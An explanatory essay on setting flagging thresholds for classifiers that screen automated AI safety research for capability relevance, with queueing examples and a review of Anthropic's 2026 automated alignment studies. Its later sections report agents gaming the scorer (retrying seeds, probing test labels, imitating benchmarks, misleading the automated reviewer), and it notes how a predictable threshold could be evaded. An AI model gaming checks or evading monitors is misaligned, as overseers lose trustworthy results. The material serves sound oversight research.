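# Flagging thresholds and the cost of over-restricting automated safety research

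## What is flagged, and who bears the cost

Research on AI safety looks for ways to stop AI systems from deceiving people, helping with serious harm or pursuing aims that nobody gave them. In automated safety research, much of this work is done by AI agents, which are programs built on a language model. They propose experiments, run them and analyse the results with little human help. Some of their findings are capability-relevant, meaning that they could also help someone build a more capable AI system, whatever their original purpose. A laboratory that worries about such findings can have another program read what the agents produce and hold back whatever looks sensitive until a person has checked it. The laboratory then has to set the threshold at which that program flags a result. A lower threshold catches more sensitive findings but also delays more harmless safety work.

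The agents improved quickly during 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that nine of its Claude agents far outscored two human researchers on one narrow problem in alignment (the part of safety research that tries to make a model's behaviour match what people intend), although their best method brought no statistically significant gain on a production model. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that agents working on ten kinds of misbehaviour found, for all ten, a training method that also helped on a test they had never seen. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In a follow-up of 18 November, OpenAI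 estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that part of that rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). These figures cover AI research in general, of which safety is a small part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that at Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one July week, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion.

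### Why the two kinds of finding overlap

A model that does what people intend is both safer and a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with a high predicted score. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained that he worked on the method between 2017 and 2020 because he wanted to build more ambitious alignment techniques on top of it. At the time, most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. His team at OpenAI refined the method until it looked ready for production, colleagues added it to the company's products, and it became part of the training behind ChatGPT.

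How much this sped up AI development is still in dispute. A commenter on the post estimated ChatGPT's effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities and credited most of it to RLHF. Christiano replied that ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the important step was releasing a conversational assistant to the public. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Both had followed the subject closely for years and still disagreed about the size of the effect after the fact, whereas screening has to happen before anyone has used a finding.

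The second example comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a language model continue patterns from earlier in a text. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, traced the influence of that work on H3 and Hyena, two model designs meant to handle longer texts with less computation than the standard transformer. The H3 paper sketches a two-layer model based on the induction-heads construction. Safety research did contribute to capability research here, but the effect was apparently limited. The post's author doubted that either design would bring advanced AI much closer, and one commenter knew of no capability gain credited to interpretability that had lasted in leading models.

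Safety and capabilities research also overlap in their tools. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that the abilities an agent needs for empirical alignment experiments "very heavily overlap" with those it needs for capabilities research. A system that raises a safety score by trial and error could probably raise a different score if its user swapped the benchmark. The set-up around the agents may therefore be more relevant to capabilities than any single result they produce. Anthropic released the set-up from its August study as open source.

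### From output to decision

A screen for capability relevance would work roughly as follows. An agent finishes a piece of work, such as a write-up, some code, a dataset or a table of results. A classifier (a model trained or prompted to recognise one kind of content) reads it and scores how capability-relevant it looks. If the score is below a threshold the laboratory has set in advance, the output goes straight to the researcher who asked for it. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the output, which means it automatically holds it for review or, in stricter designs, blocks it. With a lower threshold, the system flags more outputs.

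A flagged item joins a queue that only a few people can open. A reviewer can then release it, return it to the researcher with a request to cut or rework the sensitive part, or restrict it. Restriction means compartmentalization, where only named people or teams may see, use, or build on the finding. The review latency is the time from the flag to this decision.

Suppose an agent is trying to make a small model less prone to flattery, and discovers that dropping a certain type of training example also lets the model learn arithmetic from half the data. The classifier detects a claim about training efficiency and gives a high score. The reviewer could release the flattery result and restrict the arithmetic one if the two were separable, but the same filtering step produces both, so anyone who learns how to reduce the flattery also learns how to teach the model arithmetic with less data.

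Laboratories can screen the request before any experiment runs, instead of screening the output. This kind of screen does not have to involve a reviewer, because the system can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. A laboratory that doubts its classifier can also add a safety margin by deliberately setting the classifier to flag a band of probably harmless items.

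A laboratory can also put a second automated stage between the classifier and the reviewer, as Anthropic does when it monitors its own agents for dangerous behaviour. According to Mint, one system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human. The system looks for threats in what agents do, so the ratio doesn't show how many findings are capability-relevant, but it does suggest how little a large laboratory currently expects people to read. A capability screen built the same way would clear most of its false alarms automatically, perhaps in minutes, and only the cases the second stage could not settle would wait for a human reviewer. The risk is that both models make the same mistakes.

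### Four outcomes

The classifier can be right or wrong about an item in two ways each.

| Outcome | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | The system holds a capability-relevant finding | Reviewers, and safety researchers who had a good use for it |
| False positive | The system holds a harmless item | The researcher who waits, the reviewer, colleagues who could have built on it |
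| Miss | A capability-relevant finding passes | Potentially the public, if someone turns it into a more dangerous system |
| Correct pass | A harmless item passes | Nobody, apart from the price of running the classifier |

Even a correct flag has a downside. The finding about flattery was worth having, and holding it delays a safety improvement.

False positives mostly burden safety researchers inside the laboratory, while a missed dangerous finding would mostly harm people outside it. The laboratory may even profit from a miss, since its own product teams can use the finding. This suggests that when findings stay inside, a laboratory left to itself would flag too little. When the danger is that a rival learns something, the laboratory also has a commercial reason to be cautious, and may hold back more than safety requires.

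False positives are also easier to notice than misses. A reviewer identifies a false positive when clearing the flagged item, but a miss goes unnoticed unless the laboratory samples items that its classifier let through and the sampler recognises the problem. Complaints about delay will therefore reach management long before any evidence of misses does. A laboratory that adjusts its threshold in response to the feedback it receives will tend to raise it.

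### What a flag costs

Flagging most obviously takes up reviewers' time, and the people qualified to review are already short of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an early stage of automation in which agents run the experiments and humans make the difficult judgements: whether a result will hold outside the test, whether an agent has improved a metric without improving the thing it measures, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The people who can tell whether a training trick matters for capabilities are likely to be among those humans. The amount of work to review is also growing. Infobae, covering an OpenAI report, said that each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in the November figures, 11 times the May level. Reviewers can't safely rely on the agents' own summaries, because work that appears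 finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reported, citing the same OpenAI report.

Flagging also makes the researcher wait. The wait can be long even when the review takes ten minutes, because most of it may be time in the queue. A week's delay may do little harm if no other work depends on the result. But agents often build on each other's work. Chen and colleagues' agents posted every result to a shared forum and extended one another's code, in runs of at most 48 hours. Holding an early result for two days would prevent the other agents from using it during the run.

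Restricting a finding also withholds it from all colleagues outside the named group, however quickly the reviewer decides. This loss is very hard to measure because people rarely know what they have missed. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* calls capability side effects a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but still describes the cost of keeping it private as "really high". A commenter went further, arguing that barriers to sharing would damage a young field more than some leakage into capabilities would.

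Restrictions can also keep evidence from outside readers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". People made those redactions and, as far as the assessment shows, used no classifier. METR's staff had seen the material and could state their main conclusions, but their readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

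### The case for a low threshold

The main argument for flagging generously is that a laboratory can later release work it wrongly held back, but it cannot recall work it wrongly published.

The possible harm is also concentrated in rare cases. A commenter on the interpretability post conceded that most findings that look useful for capabilities come to nothing, but thought that a single one that did work could have a very large effect. If so, a record of harmless releases is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Another commenter argued that capabilities research is easier than alignment and has more people working on it, so a result that serves both will mostly serve capabilities. That conclusion may not follow, because one more route to a capability gain may add little if there are already many easy ones, while a workable method could help a great deal in a field that has almost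 none.

The speed of automated research strengthens the case for some form of automatic hold. Chen and colleagues write that the agents in the August study produced "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". Without a hold, other agents may copy and extend an item before any person reads it. The time available to notice a miss may also be shrinking. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing, quoted in the newsletter *AI #193* in November 2026, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The faster AI systems can turn an idea into a better model, the less a laboratory can rely on correcting a bad release afterwards.

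Christiano, however, expected the side effects of safety research to account for a small part of total progress, because few people do this research and they are not trying to speed anything up. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF before long, and that slowing progress now can lead to a more abrupt jump later. These are good reasons to doubt that the average false positive prevents anything. They apply less to the rare finding that nobody else was close to, which a low threshold is meant to catch.

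The argument from irreversibility is also much stronger for work leaving the laboratory than for work shared within it. A company can withdraw a colleague's access to a file, even if it cannot make the colleague forget the contents, but it cannot recall a published paper. That favours a low threshold for publication and a higher one for sharing between safety teams. A large volume of output makes automatic holding attractive, but low thresholds then fill the review queue, and reviewers with too much to read will start to skim.

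### The missing error rates

Choosing a threshold sensibly would require knowing how often the classifier flags harmless safety work and how often it lets a capability-relevant finding through. One search of the preprint literature found no published error rates for a classifier that sorts a laboratory's own research outputs, though laboratories may well have internal figures. The nearest public numbers are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's online monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This flag rate doesn't establish the monitor's accuracy, because it could come from an excellent monitor watching well-behaved agents or a poor one that misses most of what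 it should stop.

There are no direct measurements, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. The closest is Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which has limits on AI development work, though they apply to what people ask of a released model and not to a laboratory's own findings. The other six cases are comparisons. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers produced the kind of material that a screen would have to sort, while a monitor looked for rule-breaking. Two other Anthropic classifiers are useful because the company changed how strict they were. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the research model itself refused the work, and there was no separate threshold to adjust. Secrecy about model designs, and the rules for withholding findings at MIRI, Conjecture and Google DeepMind, depend on people's decisions about similar information. Screening in biology deals with a different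 hazard, but there too, catching more means delaying more.

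## How threshold, queue and delay are connected: a worked example

Even if a laboratory knew its classifier's error rates, it would still have to decide how likely an item must be to matter for capabilities before the system holds it. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that an item is capability-relevant, judging by everything the classifier can see. C is the cost of holding a harmless item, and L is the loss from a miss that review would have prevented. A hold wastes C whenever the item is harmless, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C. A release loses L whenever the item is relevant, so on average it costs p × L. The laboratory should hold the item when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

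p > C / (C + L).

If a miss does 99 times as much damage as a needless hold, the threshold is a 1% chance of harm, so the system should hold an item that is 98% likely to be harmless.

This old rule applies to classifiers in general. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors have a version for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) writes it as 1/(r + 1), where r is the cost of wrongly doing nothing divided by the cost of wrongly acting. This is the same formula, with r equal to L/C.

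L counts only the part of a leaked finding's potential harm that review would have prevented. It excludes, for instance, harm from a finding that the reviewer would have approved or that another laboratory was about to publish. Holding a relevant finding also delays safety researchers' good use of it, and the laboratory should subtract the harm of that delay from L.

No reliable figure exists for L, and Nixon and colleagues faced the same difficulty in medicine. They started with the probability p and calculated how many times worse a miss would have to be than a needless intervention to justify intervening, which is (1 − p)/p. For a patient with a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, failing to treat would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and they judged that it was not. For a research output with a 2% chance of being capability-relevant, the ratio is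 49. A research manager who cannot estimate L may still have a view on whether a miss is worse than 49 needless holds.

The rule also needs a probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. Relevant examples are rare in practice, so developers often train on a set where they are about as common as harmless ones. Under Elkan's correction, if half the training examples were relevant but only 2% of the laboratory's actual output is, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 16%. A laboratory that treated the score as a probability would hold far more output than the rule justifies.

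C, the loss from a false positive, is mostly waiting time, which depends on how many other items the system has flagged. The laboratory therefore cannot calculate C before choosing a threshold, because the threshold changes C.

### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve, or receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the share of relevant items caught against the share of harmless items flagged at every possible threshold. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first, catching most relevant items while flagging few harmless ones, then flattens as the remaining relevant items become hard to tell from ordinary work.

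The curve comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well the scores distinguish the two kinds of item from where the operator sets the threshold. Changing the threshold moves a laboratory along its existing curve. A stronger model or better training examples can raise the whole curve, so that the laboratory catches more at the same false positive rate. If a laboratory announces that it has halved its false positives, readers can't tell which of these happened unless it also reports what happened to the catch rate.

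### How long a flagged item waits

The simplest model of a queue has one formula for the mean time from flag to decision:

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

Here μ is the number of items the reviewers can clear each week, and λ is the number the system flags each week. The formula assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewers work as a single team on one item at a time, and that the queue has run long enough for its average length to stabilize. If λ reaches μ, the queue never stabilizes and the backlog keeps growing.

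The delay caused by extra flags depends on the gap between review capacity and load. Ten more flags a week add little delay if reviewers are idle half the time, but a lot if they are nearly always busy.

### A week of 400 outputs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory's agents produce 400 outputs a week, and eight of them (2%) are capability-relevant. Its reviewers can clear 50 items a week. The laboratory is choosing between three settings on the same trade-off curve.

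| Setting | Relevant items flagged (of 8) | Harmless items flagged (of 392) | Flags a week | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, with 5% false positives | 6.4 | 19.6 | 26 | about 0.3 days |
| Catches 90%, with 10% false positives | 7.2 | 39.2 | 46.4 | about 1.9 days |
| Catches 95%, with 15% false positives | 7.6 | 58.8 | 66.4 | grows without limit |

Moving from the 80% setting to the 90% setting raises the number of flags by about four fifths and makes each one wait more than six times as long. At the 95% setting, the backlog grows by 16.4 items every week, and after three months the reviewers would be more than four weeks behind.

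Each extra catch also brings more false positives at higher settings. At the 80% setting, the system flags about three harmless items for each relevant one. Moving to 90% catches another 0.8 relevant items a week and flags another 19.6 harmless ones, or about 25 for each extra catch. Moving to 95% flags another 49 harmless items for each extra catch.

A better classifier that caught 90% with only 5% false positives would flag 26.8 items a week, and each would still wait only about 0.3 days. To get the same wait with the existing classifier set to catch 90%, the laboratory would need enough reviewers to clear about 70 items a week instead of 50.

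The waits do not depend much on treating the reviewers as a single team. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models the items that agents pass up to humans as a queue served by several people. With five reviewers who each clear ten items a week, that model gives waits of 0.7 days at the 80% setting and 2.3 days at the 90% setting.

The delay matters most when one piece of work depends on another. A project of 20 six-hour experiments, each of which needs the previous result, takes five days without screening. If the system holds every flagged result until a reviewer decides, an average of 1.3 results are flagged at the 80% setting, which adds about 0.4 days. At the 90% setting, an average of 2.3 are flagged, which adds about 4.5 days, so the project takes nearly twice as long as without screening. Only about one project in twelve would finish without a hold at the 90% setting,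 compared with one in four at the 80% setting.

### Bursts and slow cases

Agents are unlikely to deliver their work evenly through the week, because many may start and finish together, as in the 48-hour runs of Chen and colleagues' study. Suppose that all 46.4 flags from the 90% setting arrive on Monday morning. The reviewers can finish them by the following Monday, but the average item waits more than three days and the last one about six and a half. Even at the 80% setting, which leaves nearly half the reviewers' time spare, the average wait after a Monday delivery would be almost two days.

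Uneven review times have a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the time before a review begins:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

In this formula, ρ is the share of the time that reviewers are busy and c² measures how widely review times vary. The simple formula is the case where c² = 1. A screen for capability relevance could easily exceed that, because a reviewer may dismiss most flags in minutes and then need days, and perhaps outside advice, for a single difficult one. If c² is 4, the mean time to a decision at the 90% setting rises from 1.9 days to about 4.7. An approximation for irregular arrivals has the same form. It also gives about 4.7 days if arrivals are equally uneven and review times vary only as much as in the simple formula. If both are that uneven, the mean is over a week.

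Reviewers' capacity also changes under pressure. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can make reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application. They searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. At the 95% setting, reviewers might likewise start skimming, so the queue would look manageable to a manager while they released relevant findings.

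### What a false positive really costs

C is easier to estimate once the queue is included. A flagged item waits and also delays the items behind it. In the simple model, each extra flag adds μ/(μ − λ)² weeks of waiting across all items, including the flagged one. That is about 0.6 days at the 80% setting and about 27 days at the 90% setting. The item's own wait accounts for less than two of those 27 days, so a researcher who complains about a two-day hold is reporting only a small part of the total delay.

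Suppose the laboratory decides that a miss is as bad as 1,000 days of waiting. If it calculates C at the 80% setting, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.06%, and the laboratory would flag far more items. At the 90% setting, the rule gives a threshold of about 2.6%. The items added by moving from 80% to 90% have, on average, a 3.9% chance of being relevant, which is high enough to justify a hold, but the 2% chance for items between 90% and 95% is too low. This laboratory should therefore settle near the 90% setting, despite the long waits. A laboratory that considers a miss only as bad as 200 days of waiting should flag less.

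Bartolucci and Vivo formalise this loop for people who check AI-written drafts for errors. In their model, a reviewer should check a draft when its probability of error exceeds θ/(κK), where K is the loss from an error that escapes, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the value of the reviewer's time. That value depends on the length of the queue, which depends on how much the reviewers check, so Bartolucci and Vivo have to solve for both together. When they made risky drafts more common, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers who responded sensibly to congestion checked less just when there were more errors to find.

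A laboratory could let its threshold move with the queue, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose for social media platforms in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They criticise fixed thresholds for ignoring changes in the number of posts and reviewers. Under their rule, a post goes to human review only when the expected loss from leaving the decision to the classifier exceeds the delay the review would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two, this rule came close to the best achievable result, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

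A threshold that adjusts to the queue does not carry over easily to capability screening. A platform can limit the damage from a harmful post by taking it down later, but a published training method stays published. A threshold that rises in busy weeks would also let the most through when agents are producing the most, and anyone who wanted to get a finding past the screen could wait for a busy week or create one. Bartolucci and Vivo see a related weakness in any predictable cut-off that someone is trying to evade, and suggest making some inspections random. An adjustable threshold looks more reasonable for findings that stay inside the laboratory.

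### Why misses are so hard to find

At the 90% setting, the system passes 353.6 items a week without a flag, and about one in 442 of these (0.8 a week) is a miss. A laboratory that audited unflagged items at random would have to read 442, on average, to find one miss, which would take all its review capacity for nearly nine weeks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to read about 1,320, which would take half a year at the same rate.

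No laboratory would stop reviewing flags to search for misses. At the 90% setting, reviewers have time for only 3.6 more items a week, so finding a single miss would take more than two years on average. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the miss on reading it.

Over the same nine weeks, the system would flag about 350 harmless items. When management next reviews the threshold, it may have hundreds of complaints about delay and at most one known miss. Finding no misses would be weak evidence that the threshold is too strict, since the laboratory would probably have found none whether or not the threshold was too strict.

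Naito makes the same point about human review in general. When reviewers are overloaded, undetected errors rise with the volume of submissions, but an institution can respond only to the errors it detects. This can also affect the classifier's training. If the laboratory trains the classifier only on reviewers' decisions, it learns nothing from the items it let through. Lykouris and Weng simulated a system of this kind with two types of post, one of which was harmful 95% of the time. The system never sent posts of that type to a human, because the other type always had the longer queue, so it never learned that they were usually harmful.

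### Does screening only safety teams hold safety back?

A laboratory might screen its safety researchers' output but not its capabilities teams' output, because the safety researchers publish and share more. This would slow safety work relative to the capabilities work it is meant to keep up with. As a rough estimate, safety teams that did only projects like the 20-step one would complete about 7% fewer in the same time at the 80% setting and 47% fewer at the 90% setting, while capabilities teams would lose no time.

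But they may lose some useful findings, because the screen is meant to keep capability-relevant results away from people who would use them. For the two losses to balance, findings from safety teams would have to account for about 9% of the laboratory's capabilities progress at the 80% setting, and more than half at the 90% setting. Half is hard to believe, given safety work's 6% share of research computing power at Anthropic and Christiano's low estimate of its side effects. Even 9% looks high. On these numbers, the objection is correct, and it is very strong at the stricter setting.

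However, the objection assumes that the researchers have nothing else to do during a hold. Agents that switch to another project lose much less output, although each project still finishes late. The objection also applies only to holds that stop the next experiment. Screening papers before release delays publication, but the laboratory's own safety teams can keep working with the results in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out harm from rivals and malicious users, which may be the laboratory's main reason for screening.

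A laboratory that screens its safety teams but lets its capabilities teams share freely puts its strictest control on the smaller source of the information it wants to contain. Applying the same screen to capabilities teams would be a poor fix, because most of their work is capability-relevant by design. The classifier would flag nearly all of it, and the reviewers could not keep up. Access rules would suit these teams better, restricting findings to named teams unless someone makes a case for sharing them.

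### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to send fewer items to human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a tiered system in which an automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and humans review irreversible, novel or external ones. A laboratory could, for example, let a second model clear flagged items that will stay inside one team, and send anything meant for publication to a person. Suppose the second model correctly clears half the false positives at the 90% setting and wrongly clears 5% of the relevant items. The flags that reach human reviewers fall to about 26 a week and the wait falls to 0.3 days, but the catch rate drops from 90% to 85.5%.

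Tiers can also reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo compared a manual process that took an hour per case with an AI-assisted one that averaged 51 minutes but occasionally let through an error that caused hours of extra work. The assisted process had the longer queue until the manual team was busy about 76% of the time.

A priority lane speeds up urgent work and slows down everything else. If a fifth of the flags at the 90% setting go to the front of the queue, they wait about 0.3 days and the rest wait 2.4 days instead of 1.9, while the average stays the same. Hospitals use triage software to move urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's list, and *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models the time saved from how common the disease is, how accurate the software is, how fast scans arrive and how many radiologists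 are reading them. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates several such programs at once and reports the waiting time saved or added for each group of patients. A laboratory would need the same breakdown, because every team will describe its own work as urgent.

A deadline limits the wait. If nobody has decided within, say, three days, the system releases the item. This protects researchers from an endless hold, but combined with a low threshold it can reduce the number of relevant items caught. At the 95% setting, the reviewers can read only 50 of 66.4 flags a week, and the rest go out unread. If they read in an order unrelated to relevance, they catch about 72% of the relevant items, which is worse than the 80% setting. Reading the highest scores first would avoid most of that loss, but the reviewers would hardly ever read the borderline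 cases. *SARC* lists refusal by default among the options for an overloaded queue. Here that would block about 16 unread items a week, more than 14 of them harmless. Default release seems defensible for sharing between safety teams, but much less so for publication.

Letting the agent start its next experiment during review, while the flagged result stays inside the project, removes most of the delay without releasing anything more widely. The risk is that reviewers might later have to restrict everything built on that result. At the 90% setting, an agent could finish seven more six-hour experiments before the average decision, and about three projects in ten would include a correctly flagged result. *SARC* treats human oversight as too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time in which an action can still be undone. By that standard, continuing is safe while the result stays in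 one project's files, but not once the agent posts it to a forum that other agents read.

Of these remedies, only sampled audits produce evidence about misses, but they take time from the same reviewers who handle flags. At the 90% setting, adding two audits a week raises the mean wait from 1.9 days to 4.4. At the 80% setting, adding five a week raises it only from 0.3 days to 0.4, so a laboratory that flags less can audit more of the work it lets through without adding much delay.

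Auditors can find more relevant items by reading those just below the threshold than by sampling unflagged items at random. In the band between the 90% and 95% settings, one item in 50 is relevant, compared with one in 442 among all unflagged items. This kind of audit will not find misses that the classifier scores as obviously harmless, which may be the most worrying ones. Lykouris and Weng addressed this by reserving one place in the queue for posts that the system sends to humans only to learn from them.

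Testing with planted items takes even less work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes slipping known bad outputs into the approval stream to see whether reviewers catch them. A laboratory could test the classifier, one stage earlier, in the same way by giving it, say, 50 findings the laboratory knows are capability-relevant. This would estimate the catch rate with a standard error of about four percentage points and take almost no reviewer time, but it would measure performance only on the kinds of finding that someone thought to plant.

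Finally, the laboratory can review the threshold on fixed dates instead of whenever complaints accumulate. Naito recommends scheduled, published revisions, each limited in size, for the baseline used to estimate reviewers' workload. The same practice would suit a flagging threshold and would make it harder for a run of complaints to push it up. The drawback is that the laboratory must keep a bad setting until the next review date.

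The dates would have to be close together. Naito shows that when the load grows by a constant percentage and review capacity does not, a one-off change such as a stricter threshold only delays the overload. If the laboratory's output grew by 10% a month, flags would reach review capacity in about seven months at the 80% setting and in less than four weeks at the 90% setting. If flags grew as fast as agent workdays per researcher did at OpenAI, elevenfold in six months, they would reach capacity in about seven weeks even at the 80% setting.

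Naito's analysis is about patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people send them. A laboratory can slow its own agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends pausing low-priority agents when reviewers have too much to do. The laboratory in the example would have to cut its agents' output from 400 items a week to about 224 to bring the wait at the 90% setting down to 0.3 days.

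## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: what a reviewer would have to read

Anthropic's two 2026 studies of automated alignment research describe their agents' output in unusual detail, including pseudocode and write-ups of individual methods. Neither study screened that output for relevance to capabilities, but both show the kind of material a classifier and a reviewer would have to sort.

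### April: learning from a weaker teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker model that is often wrong. The weak model stands in for humans, who may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

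Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it scored as high as it would have with correct labels.

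Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the problem, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). They shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and a remote server returned the PGR of anything they submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction and no fixed workflow. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

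The comparison favours the agents. They had several times as many working hours as two people have in a week, and they could submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents tune against the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed their answer to a single test question and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

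Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

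### August: ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the full report of the August study, extended the approach to ten alignment failures. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less.

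Other agents first surveyed the published literature. Each researcher agent then read the survey and the current leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a "mini-paper". After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to the forum before starting again.

The score was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed. On a single benchmark, this is the improvement over the original model divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score, so going from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, and that mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The gains carried over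 to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could find their weakest benchmark and fix it. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good the method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, which may be partly because the geometric mean penalizes first attempts heavily. Chen and colleagues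 do not regard this as a direct comparison, and say researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

Another experiment was closer to what a laboratory might do with its own products. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap on ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

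After each run, Claude models searched the agents' records for cheating. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 trajectories, each a record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and excluded the 39 (2.4%) that contained cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. Some trajectories fell into more than one category. Any kind of cheating that Claude models tend to miss would be missing from these figures.

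### The monitor that approved each method

The part of the study most like a screen on research output is the automated reviewer, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor that read the code for every proposed method before training and checked it against three rules. The training data could not come from the agent's own answers or those of a leading model, the method could not use any benchmark data, and no larger model could generate data for it. A second monitor compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the mini-paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the experiment. If an agent edited approved code, it had to ask for approval again.

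These rules protected the validity of the experiment. Neither monitor checked whether a method might make AI systems more capable, so a method that doubled a model's math score would have passed if it followed the rules. The monitors were also separate from the agents doing the research, whereas in other cases the research model itself declines a safety task.

Chen and colleagues do not report the monitors' error rate or delay. In a side experiment on jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), the agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained only 453, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many of the other 735 the monitors rejected. It is also unclear whether the monitors caught the ten attempts to imitate benchmarks, because the later search for cheating also counted blocked attempts.

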